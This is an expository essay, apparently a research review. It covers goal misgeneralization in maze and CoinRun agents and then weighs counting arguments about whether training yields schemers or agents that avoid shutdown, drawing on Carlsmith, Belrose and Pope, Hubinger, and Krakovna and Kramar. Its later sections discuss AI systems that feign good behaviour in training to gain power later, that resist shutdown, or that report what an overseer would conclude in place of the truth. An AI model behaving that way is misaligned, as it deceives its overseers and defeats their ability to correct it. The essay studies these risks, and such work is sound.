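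The two descriptions imply different behavior when the usual movement no longer serves the goal. If the only route to the right in a CoinRun level began with a long walk to the left, an agent with a habit of moving right would fail, while an agent with a goal might succeed. Mazes often provide such tests, because the path to the corner can lead away from it for a while. An agent that always moved up or right would get stuck in dead ends.

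Mini and colleagues found further evidence inside their maze network. Eleven of the 128 channels in one of its middle layers, each a grid of numbers, tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the numbers in these channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent towards a location they had chosen.

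An agent that had learned only a collection of habits tied to particular images would be unlikely to respond to a false cheese position in this way. But the agent sometimes ignored the false position, as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from its path to the corner.

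## Mazes with coloured shapes: how training history settles the choice

The experiments on CoinRun and similar games showed which goal an agent adopted, but they rarely varied what the agent had learned earlier. In May 2026, a research team varied this across 298 agents and used the results to develop latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training.

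The agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object throughout, while others switched to a different object in a second stage. Some mazes also held a distractor, an object that earned no reward. The training objects came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The tests added one colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond), for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair was a test environment in which every agent ran 100 episodes, and in each episode it could reach one object, the other or neither.

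The team summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Reaching neither object scores zero, so an agent usually leaves an object with a negative score alone. To test the scores, the team fitted them to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. An agent's scores therefore describe its adopted goal reasonably well.

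### What fits after training on one object

Suppose an agent trains in mazes that contain a red cross and no other object. The rewards fit the goals "red and cross", "red", "cross", "red or cross" and "any object". If every labelling of the objects is allowed, odder goals fit too, such as "a red cross, or anything that is neither red nor a cross". The coin game included an unrewarded state that had neither feature, which ruled out "accept everything". These mazes contain no such negative example until the experimenter adds a distractor.

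| Goal | No distractor | Blue ring | Blue cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red and cross" | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| "Red" | fits | fits | fits | removed |
| "Cross" | fits | fits | removed | fits |
| "Red or cross" | fits | fits | removed | removed |
| "Any object" | fits | removed | removed | removed |

A blue ring as the distractor leaves the same four possible goals as the coin game. A distractor that shares a feature with the rewarded object rules out more goals, because it shows that this feature alone is not rewarded.

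Few agents seem to have adopted the goal "any object", even when it fitted their training data. On average, the agents' scores for most objects were negative, though agents that had trained on a wider range of features pursued more objects.

### Shape against colour

After one stage of training, shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross had the most influence of any feature and black the least. The maze walls were also black, and agents trained on black objects generalized by shape.

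The number of objects that fit each goal cannot explain this. Of the 24 test objects, six are red and four have any given shape, so a preference for narrow goals would favour shape and a preference for broad goals would favour colour. Neither preference would produce a difference between crosses and diamonds. The agents' bias depended on particular features, and presumably on how easily the network detected them.

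In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues found a preference for colour. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear in about half of the 100 levels they sampled and the gem in only a fifth. They built smaller mazes in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference.

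When the alternative was a green line, however, many agents chose the line over the gem. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. An agent that detects yellow lines by their green component cannot distinguish them from green ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that much of the apparent choice between colour and shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour component, which could change with the seed. "Yellow" therefore covered several hypotheses, just as "R" in CoinRun covered both reaching the wall and going right. Their explanation is incomplete, because agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem after training on a red line against a black background, where only the red component shows the line.

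The newer experiments used red, green and blue objects, which each appear in a single RGB component and so avoid the ambiguity of yellow. They also used a different network design. Neither study compared the two designs, so it isn't clear which difference made shape more important.

### What the first stage leaves behind

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage histories. To measure it, the team compared agents that had encountered a feature only in the first stage with agents whose histories differed only in that feature.

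The training stages interacted when their objects shared a feature. Compared with an agent trained only on red crosses, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more and crosses much less. Red had already gained strength in the first stage and blocked learning about crosses. Reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably, and agents often valued crosses much less if they came second. The team found no strong effect of order when the objects had no feature in common.

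Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and then gets food after a light and a tone together, it responds less to the tone than it would have without the earlier training. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes how the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, explains this. An outcome can support only a limited amount of association, and learning slows as the total approaches that limit. The light already takes up most of that amount, so the animal learns little about the tone.

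Neural networks show a related effect called gradient starvation. The gradient is the signal that determines how training changes a network's weights. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and demonstrated the effect with pictures of cats and dogs whose light intensity differed by class. The network learned the intensity but not the animals' features, although the pictures still contained them.

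*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives the mechanism. Once a network can classify an example correctly from one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network learns little from it about other features. In a small demonstration, a classifier needed both coordinates to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the final response to the weaker one.

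In the two-stage mazes, an agent that already goes to red objects will reach most red crosses from the start of the second stage, so it has little left to gain from learning about crosses. In some cases, the agents' rewards did not drop at all when that stage began.

### Latent policy gradients, step by step

Each agent's network had 4.8 million parameters. The method replaces these parameters with ten hidden numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them.

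1. A list φ of zeros and ones records which of the ten colours and shapes an object has.
2. The latent variables w determine the object's value, v = φ·Sw. The saliency matrix S sets how quickly agents come to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.
3. If the maze holds only this object, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).
4. Training changes w in small steps that increase J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The first term is the expected reward. The second, the entropy, is largest when p is 1/2, and stops p from rising all the way to 1.
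5. The next stage starts from the w that the previous one produced.

The team chose S, τ and a common starting value for w so that the simulated preferences matched the observed ones as closely as possible. These 57 numbers are the same for all 298 agents.

The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so a stage ends when v reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, that is a value of about 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches the object 81 per cent of the time. Until then, every step moves w in the direction Sᵀφ. That direction is perpendicular to the hyperplane φ·Sw = 1/τ, the set of all w that give the object exactly the target value. A stage therefore projects w onto this hyperplane, which means that it moves w to the nearest point there:

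w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ·Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

We can reproduce the main findings in a simplified case where all features are equally salient and do not affect one another, w starts at zero, and the target value is 1. Training on red crosses raises the value from 0 to 1 and divides the increase equally between "red" and "cross". If the agent has already trained on red diamonds, "red" starts at 1/2, and training on red crosses divides only the remaining 1/2 between the two features.

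| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the second stage, the diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross gains half of what it would have gained alone. If the objects were a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 1/2, whichever object came first.

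The fitted matrix also accounts for the difference between crosses and diamonds. If w starts at zero, the matrix implies that after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63 per cent of the red cross's value and a red ring has 25 per cent. After training on a red diamond, the red ring ranks higher, with 47 per cent of the red diamond's value compared with 42 per cent for a blue diamond.

With a distractor, the simulated agent can go to the rewarded object, go to the distractor or do nothing. In the simplified case, each step raises the weights of the rewarded object's features in proportion to the probability of not choosing that object, and lowers the weights of the distractor's features in proportion to the probability of choosing the distractor. If both objects share a feature, the net change in its weight is proportional to the probability of doing nothing, so the weight never falls.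 Using a blue cross as a distractor therefore slows the growth of the weight for "cross" but doesn't reverse it, whereas candidate elimination would immediately rule out "cross" as the goal.

The team measured prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. They compared the method with a version that merged the stages and ignored their order, one that used only the last stage, and one that gave all three outcomes equal probability.

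| Method | A quarter of training histories held out | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method predicted the effects of distractors almost as well when fitted to data without them. It was less accurate at predicting the results of two-stage training from those of one-stage training, but its error was still about half that of assigning equal probabilities. When fitted to all the data, it identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs that were not near-ties. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79.0 per cent.

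### Why order matters for version spaces

A version space depends on which examples the learner has seen, not on their order. Learning that red diamonds earn rewards and that red crosses do removes the same hypotheses either way round. Any fixed rule for choosing from what remains, whether it favours the narrowest goal, the broadest or the shortest, must then make the same choice. A fixed Bayesian prior has the same consequence. After two sets of data D₁ and D₂, which are independent given the hypothesis,

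P(h | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(h) P(D₁ | h) P(D₂ | h),

and the product does not change if the two sets swap places. An agent whose final preferences depend on the order cannot be following such a rule.

The first training stage still matters after the second, because early preferences persist. The version of the method that used only the last stage also predicted much worse than the others. A fixed preference therefore cannot be defended by saying that only the last stage counts, so that the two orders leave different version spaces.

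A better answer is that each training stage changes which solution the next one favours. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear models with more parameters than the data can determine. When gradient descent trains such a model on a new task, it ends at the solution nearest to the previous weights. This rule is the same at every stage, but the solution it selects depends on where the last stage left the weights.

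In the simplified maze, training order can select different members of one version space. Suppose a set of weights fits a stage if it gives the rewarded object a value of at least 1. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, the red diamond has a value of 1.25 and the red cross has a value of 1. Reversing the order swaps these values, and both results fit both stages. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) uses the same picture of repeated projection for solution sets of this kind, which are regions and not just hyperplanes.

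This updating differs from Bayesian updating, in which the learner would carry its full posterior from one stage to the next and the order would again make no difference. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with independent normal distributions of equal width for the three weights, and learns that each rewarded object has a value of exactly 1. Its best estimate is then 2/3 for red and 1/3 for each shape, in either order. Projection gives a different answer because it carries forward only the weights, without the information that the first stage fixed the sum of "red" and "diamond".

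*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* makes this distinction for theories of conditioning. The Rescorla–Wagner model keeps a single most likely set of weights, while a Bayesian alternative, the Kalman filter, also tracks how uncertain they are. In the example, the Bayesian learner lowers its estimate for "diamond" from 1/2 to 1/3 during the second stage, although no diamond appears. People sometimes make such retrospective changes too, and *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* reports one that the Kalman filter can explain but the traditional Rescorla–Wagner model cannot. But the order of training also affects what people learn. In *Locally Bayesian Learning*, Kruschke models one such effect, called highlighting, with a chain of components that each apply Bayes' rule, although the system as a whole does not.

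Experiments on other networks support the idea that initial weights can carry a strong bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, by Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, reports on networks that learned concepts about objects varying in colour, shape, size and pattern. After ten examples and 200 training steps from random weights, accuracy ranged from 77.5 to 85.9 per cent, depending on the network design and the form of the input. When the networks started from weights produced by earlier training on similar concepts, accuracy after a single step was between 93.5 and 94.7 per cent for every combination of design and input.

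If the bias includes the starting weights, one can no longer predict the adopted goal from just the data and a general preference such as simplicity. The online essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* contrasts such "closed form" preferences with accounts that must follow training step by step. It also notes that testing a partly trained system can reveal something about the finished one if early features tend to survive, but may be worthless if later training wipes them out.

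In these mazes, training order explained only a small part of the variation. The version that ignored it had an error of 0.153 on the full data, against 0.151 for the complete method. The gap was larger when the methods predicted two-stage training from one-stage training. The team acknowledges that its model may not capture order effects fully. A fixed preference can therefore be a good approximation here, though it cannot be exactly right.

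### How far the mazes generalize

The team used one network design, one training algorithm and at most two stages. Longer sequences may behave differently. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) found that putting dissimilar tasks next to each other usually helped a linear regression model fit all of them sooner. But it also gives sets of tasks for which always choosing the most dissimilar remaining task left a large error, however many tasks there were.

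Each maze agent was also trained with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, changing only the seed, and found one that was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Some differences between individual maze agents may therefore be due to chance, although averages over many histories are more reliable.

The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. It therefore cannot represent the goal "red and cross", where an agent wants red crosses but is indifferent to red and to crosses separately. When scores were fitted directly to each agent's choices, the error was 0.125 if an object's score had to be the sum of its features' scores and 0.092 if every object could have its own score, so the assumption loses some information even in this setting. A language model's goals are unlikely to break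 down into ten features that an experimenter can list in advance.

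## Shutdown and scheming: arguments from counting goals

Experiments can show which goal a game-playing agent adopted, but nobody can run them on systems that do not exist yet. Some AI safety researchers have therefore tried to predict the behaviour of future systems by counting the goals that fit the training data. They argue that if most of these goals lead to a certain kind of behaviour, a trained system will probably behave that way.

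### Most reward vectors favour staying on

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies this reasoning to whether an agent will let people shut it down. It represents a goal as a reward vector, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. The training-consistent goals form the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward vector under which the trained agent's action in each training state has the highest expected reward.

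Their proof concerns a state that the agent never met in training. There it can shut down, which leads to a final state that it visits once, or it can do something else. They assume the following:

- The agent has learned a goal, and training picked that goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.
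- The discount factor is high, so later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones.

Suppose that shutting down is the best choice under some reward vector in the set, and that the agent could instead reach another new state and revisit it forever. With a high discount factor, the repeated visits are worth more than one visit, so shutting down can be the better choice only if the shutdown state has the higher reward. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly by staying on, so shutting down is no longer best. The swap changes only the rewards of states outside training, so the new vector also belongs to the set.

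If there are n such states, each vector that favours shutdown has n partners that favour staying on, and no two shutdown vectors share a partner. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The swap also requires that the agent had no way to reach these states during training, because a high reward on a reachable state could make an action the agent passed up better than the one it took.

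How often shutdown is the best choice depends heavily on the assumed distribution of rewards. In a small example, an agent can either shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times the reward for a single visit, so shutting down is best only if its one-time reward is more than ten times that of every room. If all four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1 in 4,000. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, it is about 1 in 8, because an agent that expects only penalties in the rooms prefers to shut down.

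The proof works as long as any two reward vectors that differ only by such a swap have the same probability, so the draw need not be fully uniform. Carnap imposed a similar symmetry when he required his measures to treat all individuals alike. An agent whose goal comes from such a draw has learned nothing about the new states, much like Mitchell's unbiased learner. Each of those states is equally likely to have a high reward, and shutdown is only one of many.

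The symmetry does not hold for an agent that generalizes. Suppose its developers rewarded it for stopping on request in many different tasks, and it learned to value the features those final states shared. A new shutdown state with those features would then probably have a higher reward than the other new states, so the n/(n + 1) result would no longer follow.

### What training might return

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves, without relying on a random draw, that training may return an agent with the wrong goal. The theorem's main application is to honesty. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" fit the labels equally well. The two goals give different answers on code whose faults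 are too subtle for the engineer to find.

If the engineer makes mistakes only outside training, the system may be honest or may simulate the engineer. If the engineer already makes mistakes in training, and the system can learn to predict them, every system that performs optimally in training simulates the engineer, because those mistakes remove the honest goal from the version space.

To say how likely such outcomes are, one needs probabilities for the goals, and counting is one way to supply them.

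### Carlsmith's counting argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines whether training could produce schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, and expect good behaviour now to serve that goal.

Scheming greatly enlarges the set of goals consistent with training. Suppose the character in the coin game knew that training would alter it whenever it missed the coin. If it wanted as much hydrogen as possible to exist in the distant future, it would fetch every coin to keep that goal. A character with almost any other long-term goal would do the same, so scheming adds a vast number of goals to the four that already fitted.

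In the strict version of Carlsmith's argument, a system that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, which claims only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

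### The same count predicts memorization

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this reasoning would also show that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes its training data can do anything on new inputs. There are more functions of the second kind, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that memorize.

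They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that fit the training data is therefore 19,999 to the power 99,999,008, and almost none of these functions gets even half of the remaining sums right. But trained networks do generalize to new sums, and wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalize better.

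Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples, which produced networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks lay close to the good solutions that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes unless one has a reason to favour some. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies indifference only to the factors that explain the rest. That version would support counting goals if an AI system had a separate "goal slot" that drove its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think it more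 likely that a system learns many context-dependent habits, and that "goal" is a name for the pattern those habits form.

Carlsmith replied in a comment on their essay. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give "Chinese" a high probability. If we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, that probability doesn't obviously change. Similarly, the fact that networks don't memorize shows that one counting argument failed, but it doesn't show that schemers are improbable.

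It would show this if generalizing networks had some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asks what that property could be. Behaving the same way in training and afterwards does not distinguish them, since a schemer pursues one goal throughout. Simplicity is a better candidate, but schemers might be simple too. Belrose and Pope suggest that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, and that a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape. This argument is at least about networks, but it leaves open whether a bias concerning raw inputs still holds for a system that reacts to what those inputs mean.

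Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their criticism of the counting argument does not support so low a number. It removes a bad reason to expect schemers, but the probability still depends on the other evidence, which they treat only briefly.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He imagines a computer that reads an endless string of random bits as its program. The string begins with a particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the bits after it can be anything. Suppose a general rule for addition takes n bits, while a memorizing program takes 2n bits of core logic and then m more to fix its answers to new sums. Among strings of 2n + m bits, 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ begin with the general rule and only 2ᵐ with the memorizing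 logic. The count therefore favours the general rule by 2ⁿ to 1. On this view, counting programs is equivalent to preferring short ones.

Hubinger then applies the count to goals. He assumes all the systems share a world model and a planning procedure, so only the goal differs. Suppose encoding the intended goal takes 20 bits, while encoding "pursue some long-term goal" takes 15 and specifying which one takes another 10. Any particular schemer then takes 25 bits and is 32 times less probable than the intended system. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 schemers, and together they are 32 times more probable. Hubinger constructed this case to isolate the effect of counting, and he thinks the simplest long-term goal is probably shorter than the intended goal anyway.

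The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but small changes to them reverse it. Carlsmith points out that a schemer must reason about things that other systems can ignore, such as when to stop cooperating. If that reasoning required six extra bits in the example, the intended system would be twice as probable as all the schemers combined.

Belrose and Pope's side of the exchange objected that a measure that gives exponentially more weight to short programs is not indifferent, and that neural networks are not Turing machines, the idealized computers on which the calculation relies. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a fuller version of the first objection in *Solomonoff induction*. Solomonoff's prior is the probability that a universal machine produces a given sequence when it reads random bits. Sterkenburg explains that feeding the machine bits from many other distributions yields the same class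 of priors, even though short programs need not be probable under those distributions. It is therefore unclear how much the theory relies on simplicity.

The choice of machine matters too. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed extra program, so description lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant. But for a particular sequence, the difference can be made arbitrarily large by choosing the second machine. A machine with a one-bit instruction for "do what the developers intended" would reverse Hubinger's result. He acknowledges the problem and proposes choosing a machine that generalizes as real networks do. That is reasonable, but the evidence then comes from observing networks, and the count adds none.

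No network can implement Solomonoff's prior exactly either, because it is not computable. Sterkenburg adapts an argument that Hilary Putnam used against Carnap. For any computable method that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, but the method never learns it.

### What random networks compute

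Neural networks do have a measurable preference for simple functions, even before training. As with the rule sets for the Florentine families, choosing the weights at random makes some functions far more probable than others. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, credit Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis with showing that this probability falls roughly exponentially with complexity. The bound has the form

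P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, which researchers estimate by compression. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The bound holds because a probable function always has a short description. Given the network's design, one can assign short codewords to probable functions, so that specifying f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. But a simple function can still be improbable, so a commenter on the online essay *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* found the bound uninteresting. The essay's author replied that experiments often find probabilities close to the bound, although the proof does not guarantee this.

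Other work supports a link between this preference and good generalization. Pakman and colleagues report that Mingard and colleagues (2025) weakened the preference by altering networks so that random weights produced more chaotic functions, and that the altered networks generalized worse. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* states that penalizing large weights, a common practice, is itself a strong preference for algorithmically simple solutions.

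A PAC-Bayes bound turns such a preference into a guarantee. Let P(V) be the total prior probability of the version space, meaning all functions that fit the m training examples. Suppose the learner picks one of them at random, in proportion to its prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

[ln(1/P(V)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

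In the addition example, the bound depends heavily on the prior, even with the same data and version space. If all functions are equally probable, P(V) is 19,999 to the power −992, and with δ = 0.01 the bound is about 9.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. If correct addition alone has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, P(V) is at least that large and the bound drops to about 8 per cent.

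This explains how networks can avoid the memorization that the counting argument predicts. But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, warn against reading it as a proof that simple functions generalize. The bound is tight only if functions that fit the data have high prior probability, which depends on the problem. A prior concentrated on complicated functions would give the same guarantee for problems that those functions solve. Classical theory connects small classes of functions to good generalization, but they know of no theorem that similarly connects the simplicity of an individual function to it.

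For goals, the bound has the same limitation as the earlier PAC guarantees. It depends on the total probability of the version space but not on how that probability is divided among the members, so a learner that strongly prefers "R" gets the same guarantee as one that prefers "C".

### Does gradient descent sample from the version space?

The bound applies to a learner that picks at random from the functions that fit the training data, whereas networks learn by gradient descent. If the two procedures usually gave similar results, one could predict what training produces by measuring how much of weight space each kind of solution occupies.

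Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the exact version of this claim "likely false" for real networks. They favour a weaker version, in which training ends up in a region of good solutions with probability roughly proportional to the region's size, but does not sample evenly within it. As this view predicts, they found that networks that had memorized their data and generalized badly occupied smaller regions. All the regions are tiny, however, and Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights would reproduce the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model, about once in 10 to the power 360 million attempts.

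Direct comparisons of randomly sampled and trained networks had given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, and found that such networks generalized worse than those trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different method to estimate the volume of good solutions, and found that in many cases a typical solution did at least as well as a trained one. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the first study used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more. They tested training sets of sizes in between, on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1.

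Random sampling was too slow at these sizes, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It moves through settings of the weights, avoiding accuracies it has already visited often, to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows the test accuracy of their smallest network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

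| Training images | Digits, typical random solution | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical random solution | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the data grew, although for a deeper network on digits it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points between 300 and 600 images. A network's design thus explains much of how it generalizes, but the training procedure still matters at these sizes. It is unknown whether the gap keeps closing in networks millions of times larger.

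Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, suggest why the match is only partial. In their model, long training settles into a Bayesian posterior modified to account for which regions training can reach. The maze agents are also evidence against exact Bayesian sampling, because their final preferences depended on the order of training, which would not affect a Bayesian posterior. A scheming solution could therefore occupy a large region and still be hard to reach from the habits a network learns first. It could also be easy to reach, if an early proxy goal grew into a long-term one. Carlsmith discusses such routes separately, because counting arguments do not cover them.

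Even exact Bayesian sampling would not be safe. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one that fits slightly better. After n examples, the log of the odds in favour of the simple one is approximately

Δλ ln n − nΔℓ,

where Δℓ is its extra loss per example and Δλ is its advantage in simplicity, which they measure by how fast the region of good solutions shrinks as the permitted loss falls. If Δλ is 50 and Δℓ is 0.01, the simple solution remains more probable until about 54,500 examples.

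If both solutions fit equally well, as "C" and "R" do, Δℓ is zero and the odds for the simpler one grow as n to the power Δλ. With Δλ = 1/2, a million examples would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. More data of the same kind would then strengthen the preference without adding evidence about what the designers intended. The formula does not determine which of the two is simpler, because that depends on the network.

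### Short functions and short goals

All these results concern the function from inputs to outputs that a network computes. A goal is at most one part of what determines that function, and the two can differ greatly in length. "Maximize hydrogen" is a short goal, but a system that pursued it by imitating a helpful assistant would need to know a lot about people, so its function would be long. "Move right and jump at obstacles" describes a short function that may involve no goal.

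The essay on simple functions shows how easily the two get mixed up. Its author imagines asking a future version of the voice assistant Siri for a story. Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great writer, and the essayist expects it to copy because that plan takes fewer words to write out. But the essayist also notes that the request "tell me a story" is the same length whichever outcome it leads to.

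Carlsmith examines how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. A capable system must understand honesty and helpfulness whether or not it values them, so its world model already contains those concepts. To make one of them its goal, it needs only a pointer, something like "pursue that". If the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough on average to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

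Whether that is negligible depends on how bits affect probability. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, as in Hubinger's calculation, 50 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If training favours short solutions only because they free parameters for other uses, 50 parameters hardly matter. Of the explanations for why simplicity matters, Carlsmith finds this second one the most compelling. Nobody has measured which of the two is closer to the truth for goals.

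If learners strongly preferred short goals, we would also expect an odd result: a system trained only to collect gold coins would adopt the simplest long-term goal available, perhaps one about hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this and finds it more natural to expect a goal related to the training. The smaller systems examined so far fit his view, since their unintended goals involved walls, corners, keys and shields, though none of these systems could have schemed. If concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, learners are also more likely to adopt the intended goal.

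Belrose and Pope add that a system can have an explicit internal objective without adopting it as its goal. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not make the system plot against lawyers. The example is persuasive for a fixed classifier that has learned from past cases, but less so for a system that reasons about the consequences of its actions, as Carlsmith's schemers do.

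### What the counts can support

Carnap's measures showed that a count of possibilities yields a probability only after someone has chosen a language and assigned weights. In the example of Bob's restaurants, counting restaurants gives "Chinese" a probability of 91 per cent, but counting cuisines gives it one third. The first count seems better because we know something about how people choose restaurants, and a city with many Chinese restaurants probably has many people who like Chinese food.

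The count of schemers has no such background knowledge to support it. It treats every long-term goal as a separate possibility but "be helpful" as only one. One could divide "be helpful" just as finely, into goals such as being helpful with a preference for short answers or with a dislike of flattery. In a language with enough of these distinctions, helpful goals would outnumber the scheming ones. Hubinger's method of counting in bits avoids arbitrary lists but requires choosing a machine. Krakovna and Kramar's proof requires a learner that treats all new states alike, whereas networks generalize because they do not treat all new cases alike.

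The strict counting argument therefore fails as an estimate of probability, but the possibility it describes remains. If a system understands its training and cares about the distant future, good behaviour in training is only weak evidence of a good goal, because schemers would behave well too. The impossibility theorem establishes a corresponding limit for any process that selects on behaviour alone. Carlsmith is right that, if we really don't know which goals networks tend to learn, it would be strange to give schemers almost no probability. His hazy argument is still a reason to investigate, though it can't be used to work out how large that probability is.

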